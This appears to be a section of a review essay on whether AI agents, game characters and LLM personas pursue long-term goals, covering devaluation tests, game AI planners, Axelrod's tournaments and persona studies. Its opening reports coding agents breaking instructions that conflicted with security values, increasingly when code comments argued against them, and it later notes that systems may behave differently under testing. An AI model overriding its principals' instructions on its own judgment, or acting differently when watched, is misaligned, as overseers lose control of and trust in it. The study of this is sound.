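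*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) provides evidence that something other than the prompt influences agents' behavior. It gave three models coding tasks with instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The models readily broke instructions that went against these values, but resisted pressure to give the values up. They tended to break more instructions over time, particularly when comments in the code contained arguments against them. If the models had simply obeyed the prompt, it wouldn't have mattered which value an instruction opposed. But the analysis of causes was limited, so the asymmetry doesn't show whether the models were pursuing security as an outcome or had learned to react to mentions of it.

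### Devaluation for machines

A simple test, related to the devaluation test, is to guarantee an outcome and see whether an agent stops working for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tried this with GPT-4. When a user who was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to get medical help. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, it suggested taking the aspirin. They also told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped trying if the user had already said "banana", but not if the user had said "apple".

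The change in behaviour is evidence against a fixed habit, because GPT-4 stopped when its behaviour no longer affected the outcome. In the banana case, the goal came from the prompt, so the test can't distinguish having a goal from following an instruction. The heart attack case avoids this problem because nobody told GPT-4 to send the user for help. But both cases are short pieces of text, and a model trained on a lot of writing about emergencies could produce the sensible reply without having a goal.

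*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) takes up this last objection. Unlike a rat, a language model has read about how people behave in psychological experiments. For example, GPT-4's scores on an anxiety questionnaire had risen after it read about traumatic events and fallen after it read a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies what a person would score after reading the same texts, and the models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may therefore only have been continuing the text in a familiar way.

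They propose, but haven't yet run, a devaluation experiment designed to avoid this problem. It has four steps:

1. Train an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make one reward worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting its value to zero in a separate phase.
3. Test the agent without feedback, as in the rat experiments.
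4. Give an untrained copy a description of the whole training history and test it as well.

If the untrained copy, or "told copy", behaves like the trained one, reading about the training is enough to produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, the training itself had some effect, provided another task shows that the copy can use such a description.

Schulz and Scheuber designed the experiment to compare two theories of compulsive behaviour in people. The theories predict different results for an agent that keeps working for a worthless reward:

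| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training | Makes little difference | Causes the problem |
| Knowledge of which response earns which reward | Poor | Intact |
| Switching off the link from cue to response | Doesn't help | Makes the agent stop |

Testing the agent's knowledge is important because an agent may ignore devaluation out of ignorance, as rats may do early in training. Switching off the link is the most informative test because it changes the agent's mechanism but not the text it reads. But researchers can do this only if they can find separate parts of the network for habits and for goals, which may not exist. The attempts to change GPT-OSS-20B's moves by altering its internal activity suggest that such parts could be hard to find.

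### Grading intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader test for deciding how much human oversight an AI system needs. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives a system from 0 to 4 points on each of five properties:

- Purpose: it keeps a stable objective.
- Foresight: it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
- Volition: it starts tasks without being prompted.
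- Temporal commitment: it sticks to its plans over time and through interruptions.
- Coherence: its steps and explanations fit together.

The average of the five scores places the system on one of five levels, from mostly reactive behaviour to persistent pursuit of its own plans. The top level starts at 3.6. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI system drafts contracts and revises them without being asked. Its estimated average of 3.0 puts it on the second-highest level, and the paper suggests that a lawyer should approve its key clauses.

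The test uses only behaviour, so outsiders can apply it without access to the model. Some of its tasks would help rule out other explanations. Distractions could reveal attraction to a cue, and vague instructions could show whether a system does more than obey its prompt. But the test has no equivalent of Everitt and colleagues' adjustment for ability, so a system may get a low score for foresight because it can't predict well or because it doesn't use that ability. It doesn't include devaluation either, so a fixed habit could earn a high score for commitment. Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as an unvalidated proposal. They add that human graders may disagree and that a system might behave differently during testing.

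Averaging also hides foresight, the property that matters most for long-term goals. A system that scores 4 each for purpose, commitment and coherence but 0 for foresight and volition averages 2.4. So does a system that scores 3 each for foresight and volition and 2 for each of the others. Both are on the same level, although only the second takes delayed consequences into account.

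## Does an agent with a fixed personality script have a long-term goal?

A fixed personality script can affect what triggers an agent's actions, how the agent carries them out, or what outcome it seeks. Only a change in the outcome it seeks gives the agent a different goal. For example, the Hoarder looks for grain on the ground and the Raider looks for villagers carrying it, but both put grain in a barn. Spectators can easily take any of these differences to mean that characters want different things, so it helps to know how developers produce them.

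### How games build personality

Many game characters run on a finite state machine, a program with a set of modes, such as patrolling and attacking, and rules for switching between them. In the spy game *No One Lives Forever 2*, some policemen are so unfit that they stop for breath every few seconds during a chase. Orkin's *Three States and a Plan* (2006) explains that the programmers did this by adding a branch to the state machine for chasing, which checked whether the character was out of breath. These policemen are after the same people as other pursuers but are worse at chasing them.

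A behaviour tree arranges conditions and actions as branches that the program tries in a set order. Designers can create a personality by reordering the branches. A guard looks cautious if "take cover when shot at" comes before "attack", and reckless if it comes after. The Hoarder's four rules would make a very small behaviour tree.

Developers say such characters have goals. *Applying Goal-Oriented Action Planning to Games* (2003) defines a goal as "any condition that an agent wants to satisfy" and reports that characters in *No One Lives Forever 2* typically have about 25, including Sleep, Patrol and Chase, with one active at a time. But each goal contained its own state machine, so "goal" was mostly the name of a routine, with checks for whether it was relevant and whether it was finished. In this sense, the Hoarder could have a goal called FetchSack.

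The same studio separated goals from actions in its 2005 shooting game *F.E.A.R.* Each action has preconditions, effects and a numerical weight. For instance, attacking requires a loaded weapon, and reloading provides one. The program searches for the series of actions that achieves the goal with the lowest total weight. Developers call this goal-oriented action planning.

In Orkin's example, a soldier, an assassin and a rat have the same two goals, Patrol and KillEnemy, but different available actions. The soldier walks through a warehouse and shoots the player on sight. The assassin runs through it cloaked, clings to a wall, then jumps down and lunges. The rat only patrols. It looks harmless by temperament, but KillEnemy is one of its goals and ranks above Patrol. Because the rat has no way of attacking, its program finds no plan for killing anyone and falls back on patrolling. The differences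 in personality come entirely from the actions available to each character.

The soldiers' goals are real in the sense that knowing them helps predict what the soldiers will do. If a player holds a door shut, a soldier tries the handle, then kicks the door, then dives through a window. But the goals are short-term, since a plan for KillEnemy ends when the target is dead. Players inferred longer plans, as when a soldier took a back route to the nearest safe cover and seemed to be outflanking them. When the last survivor of a squad called for reinforcements, players assumed that the next enemies they met had answered the call, although the program had no mechanism for summoning anyone.

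*Moody5*, a plugin for the Unity game engine, adds the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology to this kind of planner. Most of the traits change the costs of actions. Actions that involve other characters have a lower cost for an extravert, actions the character hasn't tried before have a lower cost for an open character, and actions that another character objects to have a higher cost for an agreeable one. In one of Orkin's examples, a hungry character can order a pizza at a cost of 2 or bake a pie at a cost of 8. If shyness raised the cost of phoning for the pizza to 9, she would bake the pie instead, but her goal would still be to stop being hungry.

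In *Moody5*, a conscientious character adds a new goal to a queue, whereas an unconscientious one deletes its current goal and starts on the new one. The trait determines how long a character pursues a goal, but not which goal it pursues. Testers who watched characters brew potions in a Harry Potter scene found it hard to recognise personality from actions. Agreeableness was the hardest trait to recognise, perhaps because the characters rarely had to interact.

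### Leaders who choose how to win

Personality has more influence over outcomes in the *Civilization* strategy games, where a player leads a civilization for hundreds of turns and conquest is only one way to win. *A Methodology for Player Modeling based on Machine Learning* (2013) counts six victory conditions in *Civilization IV*.

In *Civilization V*, each computer-controlled leader has a set of numerical preferences called flavors. *Vox Populi Diplomacy Guides*, written for a fan-made version of the game, explains that the program adjusts them slightly before each game. The leader Askia, for example, has a default boldness of 7, and gets 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability. Civilization Modding Wiki's *CIV5AIGrandStrategies* reproduces a note from the game's files, which says that flavors determine how likely a leader is to adopt a given "grand strategy" and that each grand strategy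 focuses the leader on one kind of victory. Patch notes in Valve's *Product Update*, apparently for the same game, say that the grand strategy should count for more when leaders choose policies and technologies.

In this system, a fixed personality influences which distant outcome the agent pursues, and that choice affects its decisions long before anyone wins. Of the commercial game systems described here, this is the best candidate for a personality script with a long-term goal. But the grand strategy might only raise the weight on soldiers or libraries, without the agent predicting what they lead to. It would then resemble the rule "plant in spring", which suits a distant harvest but includes no prediction of one. A tester could check this by disabling victory by conquest halfway through a game and seeing whether a leader pursuing conquest behaves differently.

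*New AI playing to win system*, a developer's plan for a modified *Civilization IV*, grades the pursuit of each type of victory on four levels of commitment. The first two reflect the leader's somewhat random tendencies. Separating them from the other two is useful because a leaning toward conquest is weaker than a decision to pursue it.

The numbers in a personality file may also have little effect on behaviour. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied Freeciv, a free game of the same type, in which leaders have recorded values for aggression, expansion, trade and building. Several of these traits had little or no effect in the standard program, so the researchers changed the code to activate them. Even then, a statistical model given 33 measures of each civilization's behaviour over the previous 80 turns correctly identified which of two civilizations had more of a trait only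 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 66% when the two values were at least 60 points apart. None of the eleven language models in the main comparison scored above 57% using written reports of the games. A leader's "aggression" value is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave, and even weaker evidence of what it is trying to achieve.

### Nice and nasty strategies

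Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known test of scripted personalities. He invited people to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two programs choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0.

Anatol Rapoport's entry, Tit for Tat, won both of Axelrod's tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's previous move. Axelrod called it nice because it never defects first, and forgiving because it stops retaliating when the other program cooperates again. Another entry, Friedman, cooperated until the other program defected, and then defected for the rest of the match. Joss played like Tit for Tat, but defected about 10% of the time when it would otherwise have cooperated.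 The three programs differ in their triggers, but none of them calculates how many points its moves will bring.

An entry called Downing estimated how the other program responded to cooperation and defection, then chose whichever it calculated would earn more points in the long run. It came tenth out of fifteen in the first tournament, partly because its initial estimates led it to defect at the start, which led other programs to retaliate. Success over a long match is therefore a poor guide to whether a program looks ahead.

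A better test varies how much future there is. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *w* of another. Against Tit for Tat, always cooperating earns an average of

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*),

while always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is better when 3 > 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, which means that *w* is greater than ½. A program that chose between these two courses by their expected points would switch at that value. Tit for Tat doesn't refer to *w*. If we announce that the current round is the last, it still cooperates with a partner that has just cooperated, although defecting would earn 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0.

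Tit for Tat does well because matches are long, but its rule doesn't take their length into account. It doesn't seek to beat its partner either. Since it defects only after the other program has, it can never finish a match with more points than the other. Axelrod also simulated generations in which successful programs became more common, and Tit for Tat spread. According to the historical theories of purpose, a copy produced this way has the purpose of scoring points, as does the Hoarder that came out of a tournament.

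### Four bots, one set of tests

The village game lets us compare a script with planners under the same changes. The Replayer repeats a recorded route, the Hoarder follows its four rules, and the Planner searches for the highest score. We add a second planner, the Miser, which works like the Planner except that its stored goal is to have as much grain as possible in store after turn 100, whether or not grain earns points.

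We start from the quiet game, with all six sacks east of the barn, and make one change at a time before turn 1. Announcements go to every program, and the planners can add them to their models. The table shows how many sacks of real grain each bot has stored after turn 100.

| Change | Replayer | Hoarder | Planner | Miser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Barn moved | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
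| Decoy added without warning | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Decoy added and announced | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Flood announced for turn 90 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Grain stops counting | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

**The moved barn.** We move the barn two squares west, leave the bot at its usual starting square, and update the barn's location in every program that stores it. The first trip now takes 12 turns, with 4 steps out, 6 steps back, and 2 turns to pick up and deposit the sack. Later trips are two steps longer each way than they were with the barn in its old place, so the next three take 18, 24 and 30 turns. The four trips take 84 turns, and a fifth would take another 34. The Hoarder and both planners finish with four sacks, the most any program could collect. The Replayer carries its first sack to the barn's old square and can't deposit it there. Since it can hold only one sack, it never picks up another.

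The Hoarder is therefore heading for the barn rather than a particular square. If we hadn't updated the stored location, even the planners would have gone to the wrong place, and we would have been testing whether they had the right information instead of whether they had a goal.

We put a decoy, a bag of sand that looks like grain, three steps north of the barn, where fetching it takes 8 turns. The Hoarder fetches the sand first and then the four nearest sacks, which takes 8 + 10 + 14 + 20 + 26 = 78 turns. The remaining 22 turns aren't enough for the 30-turn trip to the fifth sack. Both planners make the same mistake if they can't tell sand from grain. The Replayer has the least claim to a goal, but it does best because it ignores the bag and gets all five sacks.

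If we announce which bag is fake, both planners leave it alone. The Hoarder still fetches it, because none of its rules uses the message. Comparing the versions with and without the announcement lets us tell whether an agent fetches the fake bag because it doesn't know the bag is fake or because it can't use that information.

In the flood test, we announce that a flood will wash away everything in the barn at the end of turn 90, after which the barn will be usable again. We also add a mill two squares west of the barn, where grain is safe and counts the same as grain in the barn. The Hoarder makes its usual deposits on turns 10, 24, 44, 70 and 100, so it loses the first four and keeps the last. The Replayer does the same. The planners take their grain to the mill. The distances are the same as for the moved barn, so they store four sacks in 84 turns.

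The Hoarder and the planners already behave differently on turn 10, when the Hoarder deposits its first sack in the barn and the planners carry theirs past it. The flood is still 80 turns away but has changed what the planners do, so their horizon is at least that long. The Hoarder would behave the same way if the flood were due on turn 20 or never came.

**Grain stops counting.** We announce that grain is now worth nothing and that each turn spent waiting earns a point. The point gives the Planner a reason to stop gathering, just as experimenters charged people a cent for each attempt to collect worthless coins. Without it, every course of action would score zero, and the Planner would keep gathering because its program breaks ties by choosing whatever fills the barn soonest. In this test, the Planner waits for all 100 turns, while the other three collect five sacks each.

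The Hoarder and the Miser fail this test for different reasons. The Hoarder has no rule that refers to points. The Miser calculates the consequences of everything it does, but points were never its goal, so we devalued the wrong thing. The other announcements show the difference, because the Miser avoids the sand and the flood while the Hoarder ignores both. A bot that fails one devaluation test may therefore have a goal that the tester hasn't guessed.

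### Adding a flood rule

Suppose the Hoarder's programmer hears about the flood test and adds a line at the top of the program: if a flood is forecast, use the mill as the barn. The new Hoarder stores four sacks in the mill and does as well as the planners. Anyone who saw only this result might conclude that the Hoarder foresees the loss of its grain.

A few other forecasts show how little has changed. In the table, the flood always empties the named building at the end of the given turn.

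| Forecast | Original Hoarder | With the flood rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barn, turn 90 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mill, turn 90 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Barn, turn 110 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Barn, turn 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

When the mill is due to flood, the new rule sends the Hoarder there with its grain. The Hoarder makes deposits on turns 12, 30, 54 and 84, loses them all, and has no time to make another. A flood on turn 110 comes after the game is over, but the rule still sends the Hoarder to the mill, and the extra walking leaves it with one sack fewer.

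The original Hoarder deposits a sack on turn 10 and loses it to the flood on turn 12. The Planner avoids this loss with a solution that nobody wrote into it. It fetches the second-nearest sack first and gets back to the barn on turn 14, just after the flood. It then fetches the nearest sack and carries on as usual. The five trips still take 100 turns in total, so it loses nothing by changing the order.

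The programmer could add rules for these cases too, so a test is informative only if the script's author didn't foresee it. The Planner's author also needs some foresight, because a planner can't use a flood forecast if its model doesn't include floods. But that author only has to describe what a flood does, while the Hoarder's author has to decide how the agent should respond to each one. The best tests combine familiar things in new ways, so that a planner has all the information it needs but a script probably lacks the right response.

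### Language models with a fixed persona

A developer can also write a personality as a description and give it to a language model, which then plays the character. The text may stay fixed, but the model has to interpret it in each new situation, so we can't determine the character's responses from the text alone, as we can from the Hoarder's rules.

Some personas state an outcome directly. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simulated crisis between two fictional countries, each led by a language model. The dovish leader of Crimsonia is told to avoid war at all costs and, if possible, to unify the Crimsonian people, while the hawkish leader's instructions list unification first. How often armed conflict broke out depended on the two leaders' personas. These prompts change the order of the goals as well as the tone, so we'd expect a model that follows instructions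 to behave differently.

Other personas describe a person and leave the model to work out how that person would act. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tested such personas in a game of world conquest similar to *Risk*. The 50 personas included a retired CIA officer and a young child laughing at a street performer. Before each game, a language model playing the persona gave weights to simple rules, such as attacking when the player has at least twice as many units as the defender. The program then chose moves at random, favouring those with higher weights. Every player had the same mission, to occupy the whole map, so the personas could change only how the players pursued it.

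When GPT-4 chose the weights directly, how strategic a persona sounded had almost no correlation with how well it played (0.08 in one set of games and 0.05 in another). When the researchers instead had the model answer a personality questionnaire in character and converted its answers into weights by formula, the correlations rose to 0.49 and 0.40. A model can apparently sound strategic without playing strategically, unless something translates its persona into decisions. Even then, the result was a list of weights that couldn't change during the game, much like the Hoarder's script.

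### Scripted determinism

Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Persona*, deliberately limit how much the model decides. They call their approach "scripted determinism" and assume that any behaviour missing from the prompt will fade over a long conversation. They also restrict the model to characters who react to the user rather than lead. Their prompts have three layers: how the character talks, what it reveals only under certain conditions, and what drives it but is never mentioned. For example, one instruction in the third layer is to seek other people's approval but never say so.

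The prompt also divides the conversation into stages, such as guarded and cooperative, and specifies what moves the character from one to the next. The trigger can be something the user does or the number of turns. A character that opens up because the conversation has reached turn 20 could look just like one that has come to trust the user.

Dror and colleagues tested two characters, both teenage girls, in conversations for training therapists and parents. One conversation had 49 turns, and 16 others averaged 13. The researchers measured how much the characters repeated themselves, whether they took up new topics, and how varied their emotional language was. They compared the scores with those of human conversations. On a combined scale from 0 to 1, the two characters scored 0.92 and 0.85, while the best existing set of conversations with language models scored 0.79. Both characters also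 stayed in role when the user switched languages or made sarcastic threats.

These measure how natural the conversation is and how stable the character is. They don't show whether either girl pursued anything, and the researchers didn't compare either one with a version that had a short, ordinary prompt. The village tests would be a good way to study hidden drives. If a character really seeks approval, she should try less hard once she is sure of it, and change her approach if it starts to annoy people. If the prompt has only given her an ingratiating manner, she will behave the same way in both situations.

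### When the character can rewrite itself

In *MICROVERSE* (2026), Ng, Joshi and colleagues let language-model characters revise their own descriptions. Twenty-five characters, ranging from deeply helpful to ruthless, live on a grid where they die if they run out of water. Each has a profile that lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The original profile is permanent, but the character can edit a copy of it, and only when it has built up enough important memories to trigger a period of reflection.

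The researchers measured "identity drift" by comparing the moral boundaries in the two profiles. In nine runs of up to 300 steps, the characters added 111 boundaries, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. One wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In a separate study of three 40-step runs, the researchers varied how much memory it took to trigger reflection. Five characters out of 25 revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest.

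The 67 unrevised profiles don't show that these characters had stable goals, because many of the characters died and the higher thresholds gave the survivors few chances to reflect. The added boundaries don't show that anyone's goals changed either. Ng and colleagues stress that they measured edits to a self-description, not conduct, and nothing in the simulation makes characters keep to their boundaries. A character called Hale revised its profile five times in one run without completing a trade. The prompt also shows each character its old and new profiles side by side, which may suggest to the character that it should have changed.

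### Aspirations and stage goals

*E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates a stable character from its changing objectives. In this simulation of everyday life, each character's background, personality, habits and long-term aspiration are fixed. A PhD student, for example, may aspire to become a professor. The character also has "stage goals", such as submitting a paper, which it can adopt, pursue over many days and complete. The program chooses a smaller task for each part of the day. The researchers added this level because characters who acted directly on their stage goals finished months of research in a few days.

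*E²Sim* simulated ten characters for 60 days and compared the results with four simpler methods, in which a language model wrote the characters' actions directly. A language model also scored the results. In *E²Sim*, 22.3% of actions were near-copies of others, compared with 60.5% to 73.5% for the simpler methods. It also produced at least twice as many connected series of events that the scoring model rated as meaningful. *E²Sim* scored 52.1 out of 100 on consistency, which measures whether changes in a character follow from its earlier experience, while one of the simpler methods scored 56.5. The researchers ran each method only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

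The most informative result came from continuing the simulation for another 14 days without letting characters adopt new stage goals. At first they still had old projects. By the second week, they had no active project in 30% of the periods, compared with 1% in the full system. The average length of a new series of related actions fell from 8.7 to 2.0. One character, Mei, went from arranging cover for other people's breaks to repeatedly taking breaks. Yet the consistency score rose from 53.6 to 58.5.

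Mei's personality and aspiration were the same in both versions. A character can therefore stay true to its description, and even score better for consistency, without working toward anything. The result also shows that an aspiration written in a profile doesn't produce projects by itself. In *E²Sim*, a separate process has to turn the aspiration into stage goals.

But we can't tell from this how much the aspiration contributes when that process is working. The student might write papers to become a professor, or because language models tend to have PhD students write papers. To find out, a tester could change the aspiration, say to opening a restaurant, while keeping the student's personality and habits the same. Or the tester could keep the aspiration and have the student learn that universities will no longer appoint professors. If new stage goals changed accordingly over the following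 weeks, that would be evidence that the aspiration was guiding them.
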